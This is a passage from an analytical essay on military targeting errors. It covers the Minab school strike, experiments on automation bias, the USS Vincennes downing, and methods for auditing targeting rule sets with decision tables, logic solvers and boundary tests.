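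That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for both MIDB and its planned replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is meant to automate more of the work. Both are in use, but MARS is years behind schedule and MIDB remains the authoritative source. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". MIDB is still the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026. Comparing the two lists is therefore a weak check. If nobody has recorded in the database that a building is a school, the building can appear as a target and be missing from the no-strike list.

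Once President Trump had decided on war, analysts had thousands of records to update. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* reported that they prioritized mobile missile sites and aircraft that threatened American forces over fixed sites. They had not finished when the bombing started, and much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was over ten years old. MIDB and MARS both carried warnings that such records needed checking. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved targets anyway, and two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason.

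The site still went through some form of review. Military experts told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that staff would normally check each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they noticed an anomaly, ask for software to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did so here. US doctrine also provides for "target vetting", an optional step in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this on the opening day of a campaign. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether it used vetting. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked this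 target with Israel's military.

### The dead and the inquiry

Published death tolls differ.

| Source of the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as Straight Arrow News reports them | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Los Angeles Times, June 2026 | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |

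The number 168 seems to have changed meaning as outlets repeated it. In the table, 168 is the number of children killed, but *Do not forget Minab*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, gives it as the total killed, including teachers and relatives. The article also reports that the Minab prosecutor later counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, which matches Amnesty's figures. In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News, in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, that every figure came from the Iranian government. Later counts agree more closely, but the match between Amnesty and the prosecutor is only weak confirmation if Amnesty relied on Iranian records. The best-supported estimate is more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

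By 11 March, military investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Centcom's commander had appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead a full inquiry. The general submitted the results in April, but the Pentagon has not published them, so outsiders know them only through unnamed officials. In September, officials involved in the inquiry described an accumulation of smaller failures:

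- The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
- The order for an overwhelming first strike shortened the time for checking targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.
- Some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
- Nobody from Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Staff cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and planners had not involved it.

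In the same month, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions. The United States denies targeting civilians and has not publicly accepted responsibility. Trump said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

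In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the US elections at the earliest. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would compel their release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that the government had still not named the causes.

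### The dispute over AI's part

Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the people who compile target lists were to blame. The compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake and might have prevented it, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images would have revealed the school.

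Critics point to the speed and number of the strikes. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Officials involved in the inquiry later said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

These positions are compatible, because the officials are explaining how the wrong label arose and the critics are explaining why it survived until the strike. The available evidence favours the officials on the label's origin, since it predated Maven's use in this war and nobody has produced evidence that software created it. The critics have a good case on its survival, but haste can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers also failed to update the record during years when nobody was rushing them. Haste matters more in explaining the response to the warnings.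 If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew the data were old and went ahead to save time.

The claim that AI might have caught the change assumes somebody had set it to look for such changes. Some Centcom staff apparently believed Maven did this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published its error rates.

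Such a tool would not need to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have changed use, and that software flags 90% of the changed sites and 5% of the others. It flags 18 changed sites and 49 unchanged ones, so analysts can find most of the mistakes by examining 67 targets instead of 1,000. The danger is that they stop examining the other 933, which include two civilian sites. (Military Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier and concern recognising objects, so they are poor evidence about a tool that compares old and new images.)

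Public evidence establishes that the building was a school and that its separation from the base was visible years before the strike. It doesn't show what Maven contributed beyond passing on the old label. According to the Los Angeles Times, the site "emerged" from the software as a recommended target for the first day, but no published account explains whether Maven ranked it using any evidence besides the old label. Maven also includes Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, but no public evidence shows whether Claude processed this target.

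It is also unclear whether the database warnings appeared on Maven users' screens. If they did, staff had little reason to assume that data without an alert were sound. If the warnings were lost between MIDB and Maven, that would be a serious design fault, whoever was responsible. Most later articles repeat CNN or Bloomberg, whose reports the Los Angeles Times carried, so the number of articles adds little confirmation. The inquiry's report could settle several of these questions if the Pentagon published it with the technical findings intact.

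### Expiry dates and rechecks

A label with an expiry date reverts to "unknown" unless somebody renews it. The right date depends on how often things of that kind change. Suppose 1% of military buildings pass to civilian use each year. On a list of 1,000 buildings labelled military ten years ago, about 96 would now be civilian. More frequent checks reduce that number but take more time. The next table is based on 10,000 records and four hours per recheck.

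| Time between rechecks | Analyst hours a year | Stale records on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4,000 | About 490 |
| 2 years | 20,000 | About 100 |
| 1 year | 40,000 | About 50 |

Rechecking records every two years instead of every ten takes 16,000 extra hours a year and removes about 390 stale records. Rechecking every year takes another 20,000 hours a year and removes only 50 more. These figures hold only if every recheck finds the change and somebody enters it, which did not happen in Minab.

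Properly rechecking targets can be slow. After relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, US intelligence staff took more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets there, even with new satellite images. Trained targeting staff are also scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

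An expired label can trigger a warning or block a strike. A warning doesn't delay the strike, but commanders can ignore it, as they reportedly did in Iran, and if most of a list carries the same warning, it doesn't help anyone pick out the school. A block is harder to ignore, but it could lock most of a country's target list when that country comes under sudden attack. A compromise is to block the strike until somebody makes a quick fresh check or a named commander records why the attack can't wait. At 15 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets against a current image and public maps would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. Such a check would probably have found the school, given the website and the painted playground, though this is easier to say in hindsight. The United States chose when this war began, so urgency is a weaker excuse than it would be for a country under attack.

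Entries on a no-strike list should not expire the way "hostile" labels do. When a "hostile" label lapses, a force loses permission to attack until it has looked again. If a hospital's entry lapsed, the hospital would lose its protection because no one had reviewed the entry in time. A hospital should be checked when its entry is old, but it should stay on the list in the meantime.

Analysts who can't check everything have to choose what to check first. Starting with mobile missile launchers made sense for protecting American forces, and a launcher's recorded position can be useless within an hour. But that order gives little weight to civilians, who are more likely to be in a building that has changed use. Analysts could reserve some time for fixed sites near homes or roads, though this would leave some launchers unchecked.

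The question that a reviewer answers also matters. An analyst who sees "naval facility" and looks for anything that contradicts it may overlook a playground at the edge of the picture. A second analyst could receive only the coordinates and a recent image and describe what is there. That takes more staff time and withholds context that is sometimes essential, since an underground command post may look like a car park, so somebody still has to compare the description with the old intelligence. (How people respond when software has already given them an answer is a separate problem.)

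Civilian-harm teams can do some of this work by mapping who lives and works around a target. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all the top commanders Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled in 2025 wanted to keep the programme intact, and he cut it anyway. By August 2026, his department was considering restoring part of it. The whole mission once had around 200 people, a small expense for the Pentagon. It is uncertain whether the team would have caught the Minab error, because it might have started from the same database.

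### Recorded reasons and corrections

If a label is stored with the reasons for it, it can be withdrawn when one of them stops being true. If the record for the Minab building had included "inside the naval compound's wall", the fence built in 2016 would have made that reason false, and software could have returned the label to "unknown" as soon as someone reported the fence. Recording reasons takes time, because analysts must write them for thousands of sites, and they will be tempted to paste the same sentence into each. Secrecy is harder to deal with. If the reason comes from an informer inside the base, the agency can't show it to everyone who uses the label. It could still share the date of the observation, the type of source and the analyst's level of confidence, which would be enough to show that a label was old.

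The most reliable way to correct a label everywhere is to keep it in one central record that each system checks when it needs the label. The Pentagon's revised doctrine similarly recommends that staff share standard target data and "not rely on local databases". But connecting old, secret systems is expensive, as the delays to MARS suggest, and a ship that loses its data link still needs a local copy. A central record also spreads mistakes faster. If an analyst wrongly marks a missile base as abandoned, or an intruder does so on purpose, every unit gets the wrong label at once.

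A remark like the one from 2019 therefore shouldn't change a label by itself. It could suspend the label until a second analyst has checked it, though mistaken remarks would then delay some attacks on real military sites. The system must also track where the label has gone. By the time the second analyst agrees that the building is a school, its coordinates may already be in a strike order or loaded into a missile, in which case somebody has to contact the crew.

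## Whether human review catches the errors

Staff reviewed the record of the Minab site several times after 2019 without correcting the wrong label. Armed forces still tend to answer worries about faulty rules by saying that a person decides whether to attack. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

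The defence of human review needs four premises:

1. The reviewer has evidence that the rule did not use.
2. The reviewer has time to examine it.
3. The reviewer can recognise a wrong label.
4. The reviewer is free to reject the label.

If all of these hold, a harbour rule that marks fishing boats as hostile costs little more than an officer's time. If one fails, the officer may add nothing but a signature. (A force might still want a person to hold responsible, but that doesn't save the fishing crew.)

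### Evidence the rule did not use

The harbour rule marks about 59 vessels a year as hostile, of which 9 are attackers. An officer who checks each label on the same radar screen will see a fast, inbound, silent boat each time and confirm all 59. This check can catch software that misapplies the rule, but it can't clear a fishing boat that meets the rule's conditions.

A camera would give the officer new information. Suppose that with it the officer clears 80% of the harmless boats and mistakenly clears 10% of the attackers. But fishing boats mostly trigger the rule when they run home ahead of bad weather, and in a storm the camera shows only grey. The last row of the table assumes that 40 of the 50 false alarms and 3 of the 9 attacks happen in storms, and that the officer accepts the label when the camera shows nothing.

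| What the officer can see | Harmless boats still marked | Attackers still marked | Share of marked boats that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the readings the rule used | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| A camera that works in all weather | 10 | about 8 | 45% |
| A camera that shows nothing in storms | 42 | about 8 | 17% |

A separate source of evidence helps only if it works when the rule goes wrong. Storms remove nearly all of the camera's benefit, and testing it in fine weather would not reveal this.

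*Who is controlling whom?* describes an imagined defence against a drone carrying a bomb towards a stadium. Software calculates where to bring the drone down with the least harm, and an operator either confirms the site or vetoes it and picks another from the software's options. If the software's population data omit a street market, the operator will catch the mistake only by knowing about the market from another source.

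### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, or an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. At the harbour, an officer makes the first error by accepting the "hostile" label on the fishing boat and the second by ignoring the slow trawler full of explosives. Reviewing "hostile" labels can't prevent the second error, because the system never labels the trawler hostile.

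Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust one's own judgement over a system's advice even when the system is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the two as separate problems because training that reduces one may not reduce the other. An officer who overrules a label is probably making a mistake if such labels are right 99 times in 100.

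### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

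Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

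The 25% counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it is not an error rate. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have got 50%, so they could barely tell the aircraft apart and had little reason to prefer their own answers.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

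| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The difference in the second row is statistically significant, but the difference in the third is not. The 3.9% is a share of all 516 rounds, including those in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

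Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The counts cast doubt on this because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. If rounds with agreement are included, a cadet who was right, got the AI's agreement and kept the answer would count as not following correct advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so much of the 44.4% could be such cases. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

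Counting those rounds would also make automation bias look rarer than it was, because wrong advice can't mislead a participant who has already given the same wrong answer. If participants started out right as often as they did during practice (77% for cadets, 52% for the public), cadets gave up a right answer after wrong advice about 10% of the time, and the public about 35%. The cadets' advantage is larger on these rough estimates.

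The cause of the advantage is less clear. The cadets knew more about AI, but AI background had no significant effect in the model, which also controlled for practice scores, trust in AI, age and sex. General military training might explain the gap, or the kind of cadet who volunteers for a survey (236 of the 529 invited completed it, for a small course bonus). The members of the public also took part three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

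Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training (8.5% against 4.6%). The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and paying attention to testing is sensible. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer could likewise rely on unfounded claims about testing in a sales brochure.

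### Firing on a robot's advice

People deferred much more often in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Each participant did 12 trials of a simulated drone mission:

1. Eight images flashed past for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies.
2. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried.
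3. A robot agreed or disagreed, at random.
4. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

Participants did not know that the advice was random, and they never learned which answers were right. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could mean killing children, and the robot warned them in its opening speech that it could be wrong.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
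|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Right before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them. The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and participants still reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time when a plain machine disagreed with them in text.

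Deferring to the robot was reasonable given what participants believed. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. But they misjudged the robot's accuracy, about which they had no evidence. They were more willing to reverse an "enemy" answer than a "civilian" one, so they deferred somewhat less when deferring would have led to a killing.

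The contrast with Horowitz and Kahn's 23%, which covers all rounds, is smaller than it looks. Their adviser was right at random, so it disagreed with participants in about half the rounds. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser shared, they switched their answer in up to 46% of disagreements.

Holbrook's participants could study the image for as long as they liked before answering, but with the symbol gone, they learned nothing by looking longer. Cadets who could check an aircraft against a guide seldom followed wrong advice. The tasks and participants differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that extra time helps only when reviewers have information to check.

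### What the simulations can show about combat

None of these percentages is an estimate for a warship or a targeting cell. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Professionals have training, colleagues and other sources of information, and would probably stop using a system that was right only half the time.

Other differences suggest that real reviewers could do worse. Participants in all three studies gave their own answers before seeing any advice, whereas the harbour officer sees "hostile" as soon as the boat appears. A real system may also be right for weeks, which gives its users little practice at catching mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. None of the three studies tested errors of omission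 or people who were afraid of dying.

The experiments show that people who are free to disagree don't reliably do so. Holbrook's participants usually went along with the advice even though they could reject it without penalty.

### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all roughly 290 people on board. The fullest official account is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which combines Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry with reviews by his superiors.

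The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, a second operator saw an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded only the airliner's code. The second operator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because his IFF display's range setting did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. From then on, most of the team treated the track as an F-14.

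As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer repeatedly called out that it was losing altitude. The ship's data tapes show that it had climbed steadily since take-off. When the ship fired its first missile, Aegis recorded the aircraft at 12,950 feet and still climbing, but several of the crew remembered it at about 7,800 feet.

The petty officer's console showed the correct altitude. The air-warfare officer's did too, but he passed the false report to the captain without looking at his console. He testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him. The captain was following the gunboats on large screens that could not show altitude in real time. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that the captain had less than a minute to decide.

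Three other members of the team supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. Much of the team was listening to the same voice circuits, so their agreement may have added very little evidence. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, the captain judged the aircraft to be no threat.

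Fogarty concluded that if the captain had relied only on the ship's data system, he "might not have engaged". The people involved introduced an error that was not in the system's data, so the case is evidence against trusting human judgement as well as software.

Kahn and colleagues describe the USS Vincennes's 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result. The official record contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The system had the correct altitude and IFF code, but the crew failed to read them.

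Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

If Crowe is right, accurate readings alone might not have saved the airliner. Even with perfect data, an aircraft version of the harbour rule would also have marked Flight 655, because it was fast, inbound and silent. The silence was weak evidence, since the cruiser sent five of its warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one, and the inquiry found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

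The Department of Defense was judging its own side, so its conclusions that nobody aboard was culpable and that Iran bore much of the blame deserve some caution. The altitude finding is more reliable, because it comes from the tapes, agrees with testimony from the *Sides* and reflects badly on the crew. It also corrected the military's first account, in which the crew's mistake had passed up the chain of command as fact. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor.

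### Time and freedom to refuse

The *Vincennes*'s captain had about as long to decide as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. One officer who used Lavender reported spending 20 seconds on each target, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong. A minute can be enough to read a number off a console, so the length of a review matters less than whether the reviewer consults the right source.

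The captain was free to hold fire, and did so once. He had told headquarters that he would engage at 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. He was also under pressure to act, because his crew might die if he wrongly rejected the label. Rules of engagement revised after an Iraqi attack on USS *Stark* the year before also stressed that commanders need not wait for an enemy to shoot first and had a clear duty to protect their crews.

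Office procedure can discourage reviewers from rejecting labels without forbidding it. An analyst who must write a paragraph to reject a label, but only click to accept it, will probably reject fewer. Kahn and colleagues point out that organisations may instruct staff, through standing procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual reviewers to be sceptical won't correct this, because the fault lies with the organisation.

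### When review helps

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who has different information and has not yet heard the label. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced excessive trust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. They are unlikely to be enough alone, because Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed.

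Showing the reasons for a label can also help if they give the officer something to check, unlike a bare "threat score 87". Kahn and colleagues report that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work best when they prompt people to verify the output independently. Wording may also matter. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people labelled targets together with a software agent that never gave its reasons. They distrusted it most when its messages said what it "thinks" a target is, rather than that it had "marked" one. The researchers suggest that "thinks" may have prompted people to ask why. If so, the more confident "marked" made people less likely to ask a useful question.

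Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong. Let p be the share of cases that the reviewer gets right and q the share that the system gets right, with independent errors. When they disagree about whether a boat is hostile, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the system is

**q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + p(1 − q))**

This exceeds 50% only if q is greater than p. A reviewer who is right 72% of the time, like Holbrook's first group, should side with a system that is right 90% of the time, because in a disagreement the system will be right 78% of the time. If the system is right only half the time, that figure falls to 28%, and the reviewer should keep the original answer. (This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are.)

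An average error rate can still mislead. In fine weather, 6 of the 16 boats that the harbour rule marks as hostile are attackers (about 38%), but in storms only 3 of 43 are (7%). An officer who knows only the yearly average of 15% will trust the label too much in a storm, when the camera doesn't help either.

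## Auditing a rule before it is used

Before a rule is used, its author can take weeks to consider every kind of boat it might classify, while nobody is in danger. An officer who later checks a "hostile" label has perhaps a minute to consider one boat. Most methods for auditing a rule come from ordinary software engineering, and the first can be done with pencil and paper.

### The harbour rule in twelve rows

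In the harbour rule, a vessel is either fast or slow, and either inbound or not. An auditor should give the reply three possible values: the crew answered, the crew stayed silent when asked, or nobody asked. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. The software uses the closed-world assumption, so it treats a missing reply as a "no". As a result, the rule labels two of the twelve combinations hostile and leaves the other ten unlabelled.

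Suppose the author tries to fill the blanks with two more rules:

1. A fast, inbound vessel with no reply on record is hostile.
2. A vessel that has answered is an assumed friend.
3. A slow vessel is neutral.

| Row | Speed | Direction | Reply | Label | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Inbound | Answered | Assumed friend | |
| 2 | Fast | Inbound | Silent | Hostile | |
| 3 | Fast | Inbound | Never asked | Hostile | The author would reject it |
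| 4 | Fast | Other | Answered | Assumed friend | |
| 5 | Fast | Other | Silent | None | No result |
| 6 | Fast | Other | Never asked | None | No result |
| 7 | Slow | Inbound | Answered | Assumed friend and neutral | Conflict |
| 8 | Slow | Inbound | Silent | Neutral | The author would reject it |
| 9 | Slow | Inbound | Never asked | Neutral | The author would reject it |
| 10 | Slow | Other | Answered | Assumed friend and neutral | Conflict |
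| 11 | Slow | Other | Silent | Neutral | |
| 12 | Slow | Other | Never asked | Neutral | |

Two of the twelve rows have two labels each, and two have none. Counting the labels would not reveal the missing ones, because the first rule supplies two labels, the second four and the third six, for a total of twelve.

The programmer determines what happens in a row without a label. The screen might show a blank, or the software might keep the track's previous label. Keeping the old label is dangerous here. If a silent boat that was fast and inbound turns away, it moves from row 2 to row 5 but stays labeled hostile because no rule replaces the label.

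In the rows with two labels, the result depends on the order of the rules. A slow boat that answered is labelled an assumed friend if the software stops at the first rule that applies, but neutral if later rules overwrite earlier ones. This conflict is fairly harmless, but another rule set could have one between "neutral" and "hostile". Someone who put those rules in alphabetical order just to tidy the list could then change who gets shot at.

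A program can find blanks and conflicts, but only a person who knows the rule's purpose can spot the problems in rows 3, 8 and 9. Row 3 covers a crew that nobody called, which the formula counts as "not answered". The attacker in the slow trawler falls under row 8, and row 9 labels a boat neutral before anyone has spoken to its crew. The rule's author will probably catch more of these problems by writing down the right label for every row before looking at what the rules produce.

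Three changes fix the rules. The first rule now requires that someone sent a query, the third applies only to slow vessels that are not inbound and have not answered, and any row without a label is marked "unknown". The revised table has one hostile row, four assumed friends, two neutrals and five unknowns.

Row 2 still contains both the attack craft and the fishing boat running ahead of the storm, and no single label is right for both. The author would need to add a column for something that differs between them. The table also has no rows for boats whose speed or direction the software couldn't measure. Adding "not measured" as a value for each brings the table to 27 rows and gives the author 15 more labels to decide.

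### Checking large rule sets

Real rule sets quickly become too large to check by hand. A table of every combination of 20 yes-or-no conditions has 1,048,576 rows, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,900 hours.

Programmers had this problem with expert systems, which apply written rules collected from specialists. In 1982, Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe of Stanford University described a checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on cancer drugs. The checker grouped the rules that set the value of the same item, tabulated the combinations of their conditions, and listed conflicts, duplicates and missing combinations. Someone with medical knowledge then had to decide which missing combinations mattered.

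The checker also looked for rules that a broader rule makes redundant. Suppose the harbour's rule set contains both "fast, inbound and silent is hostile" and, from another officer, "fast and silent is hostile". Everything that meets the longer rule also meets the shorter one, so tightening the longer rule after a false alarm will change nothing. The officer who tightens it may not find out until the next false alarm.

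In 1996, Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson applied similar checks to the written requirements for TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. They found gaps and conflicts in a specification that many engineers had already worked on. Some of the reported problems were false because their method could not always detect that two conditions exclude each other. In the harbour, such a tool might report a conflict for a boat that is both under 10 knots and over 20.

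Later work on decision tables treats each rule with numeric conditions as a box. One side of the harbour rule's box covers speeds from 20 knots upwards, and another covers inbound courses. If two boxes with different labels overlap, the rules conflict, and any space outside all the boxes is a gap. The software compares the edges of the boxes, so it doesn't have to list every possible speed. It would detect that "over 20 knots" and "under 20 knots" leave out a boat doing exactly 20, which people reading the rules tend to miss.

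### Searching for a counterexample

A table check finds rows with the wrong number of labels. To find a wrong label automatically, the rule's author has to write down what must never happen. For the harbour, one such condition could be that a vessel is never labelled hostile if nobody has asked it to identify itself.

A logic solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of statements true together. The author gives it the original harbour rule and asks for a vessel that breaks the protection:

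Hostile(x) ∧ ¬Asked(x)

The search goes like this:

1. The solver sets "asked" to false, because the second part requires it.
2. The author has told it that crews reply only when asked, so it also sets "answered" to false.
3. The rule makes a vessel hostile only if it is fast, inbound and has not answered, so the solver sets "fast" and "inbound" to true.
4. Nothing contradicts anything else, and the solver reports a counterexample: a boat coming in at 20 knots that nobody has called.

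The repaired rule requires that somebody asked. Step 3 therefore requires "asked" to be true, but step 1 has already set it to false. No values can satisfy both steps, so the solver reports that no such vessel exists. This proof covers every possible combination of the readings, whereas a test on a million simulated boats covers only the combinations in that sample.

On harder problems, the solver guesses a value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It records which guesses caused the contradiction so it doesn't try that combination again. In the worst case this can still take too long to be practical, but engineers routinely use solvers on problems with thousands of conditions.

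The same method can compare two versions of a rule set:

HostileNew(x) ∧ ¬HostileOld(x)

The search returns vessels that the new version of the rule marks as hostile and the old version did not. When the harbour added its exception for rescue launches, this search would have found the silent fishing boat tied to a launch's side, which became hostile under the rule against raiders. Replaying recorded tracks would reveal the problem only if the system had already recorded such a rescue.

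Solvers also report cases that can't happen, such as a boat doing 20 knots at anchor. The rule's author excludes them by adding assumptions about the world, but a false assumption can hide a real error. Suppose the author adds that every inbound boat gets a query within a minute and that the rule applies only after that minute. The solver will then find no counterexample to the original, faulty rule, because these assumptions exclude every case in which the rule is applied to a boat that got no query. Those cases can still occur if the harbour's transmitter fails.

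A rule that never labels anything hostile would satisfy every protection against a hostile label, so the author also needs to specify cases that the rule must label hostile. For example, it must label a boat hostile if the boat is inbound at 30 knots and has ignored two working queries.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that a solver can sometimes check a learned classifier. They examined small neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, proved some safety properties and found cases that violated others. They could write the properties as formulas because the inputs were quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody can write "no picture of a fishing boat is hostile" as a formula about pixels, so the developers of a navy's photograph classifier have to rely on tests.

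### Testing the boundaries

The working program can also differ from the rule the author checked. Programmers confuse "at least" with "more than", or use a measurement in the wrong unit, so testers concentrate on values at and around each limit. The limits in this table are invented.

| Condition | Values to try | A fault this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fast means at least 20 knots | 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1 knots | The program requires more than 20 |
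| Speed is in knots | 11 knots | The radar sends kilometres per hour, so 11 knots arrives as 20.4 and counts as fast |
| Inbound means within 30° of the course to the harbour | 29°, 30° and 31° on each side, including courses near north | The program thinks that 359° and 1° are 358° apart |
| A crew has 60 seconds to answer | Replies after 59, 60 and 61 seconds | A late reply never removes the label |

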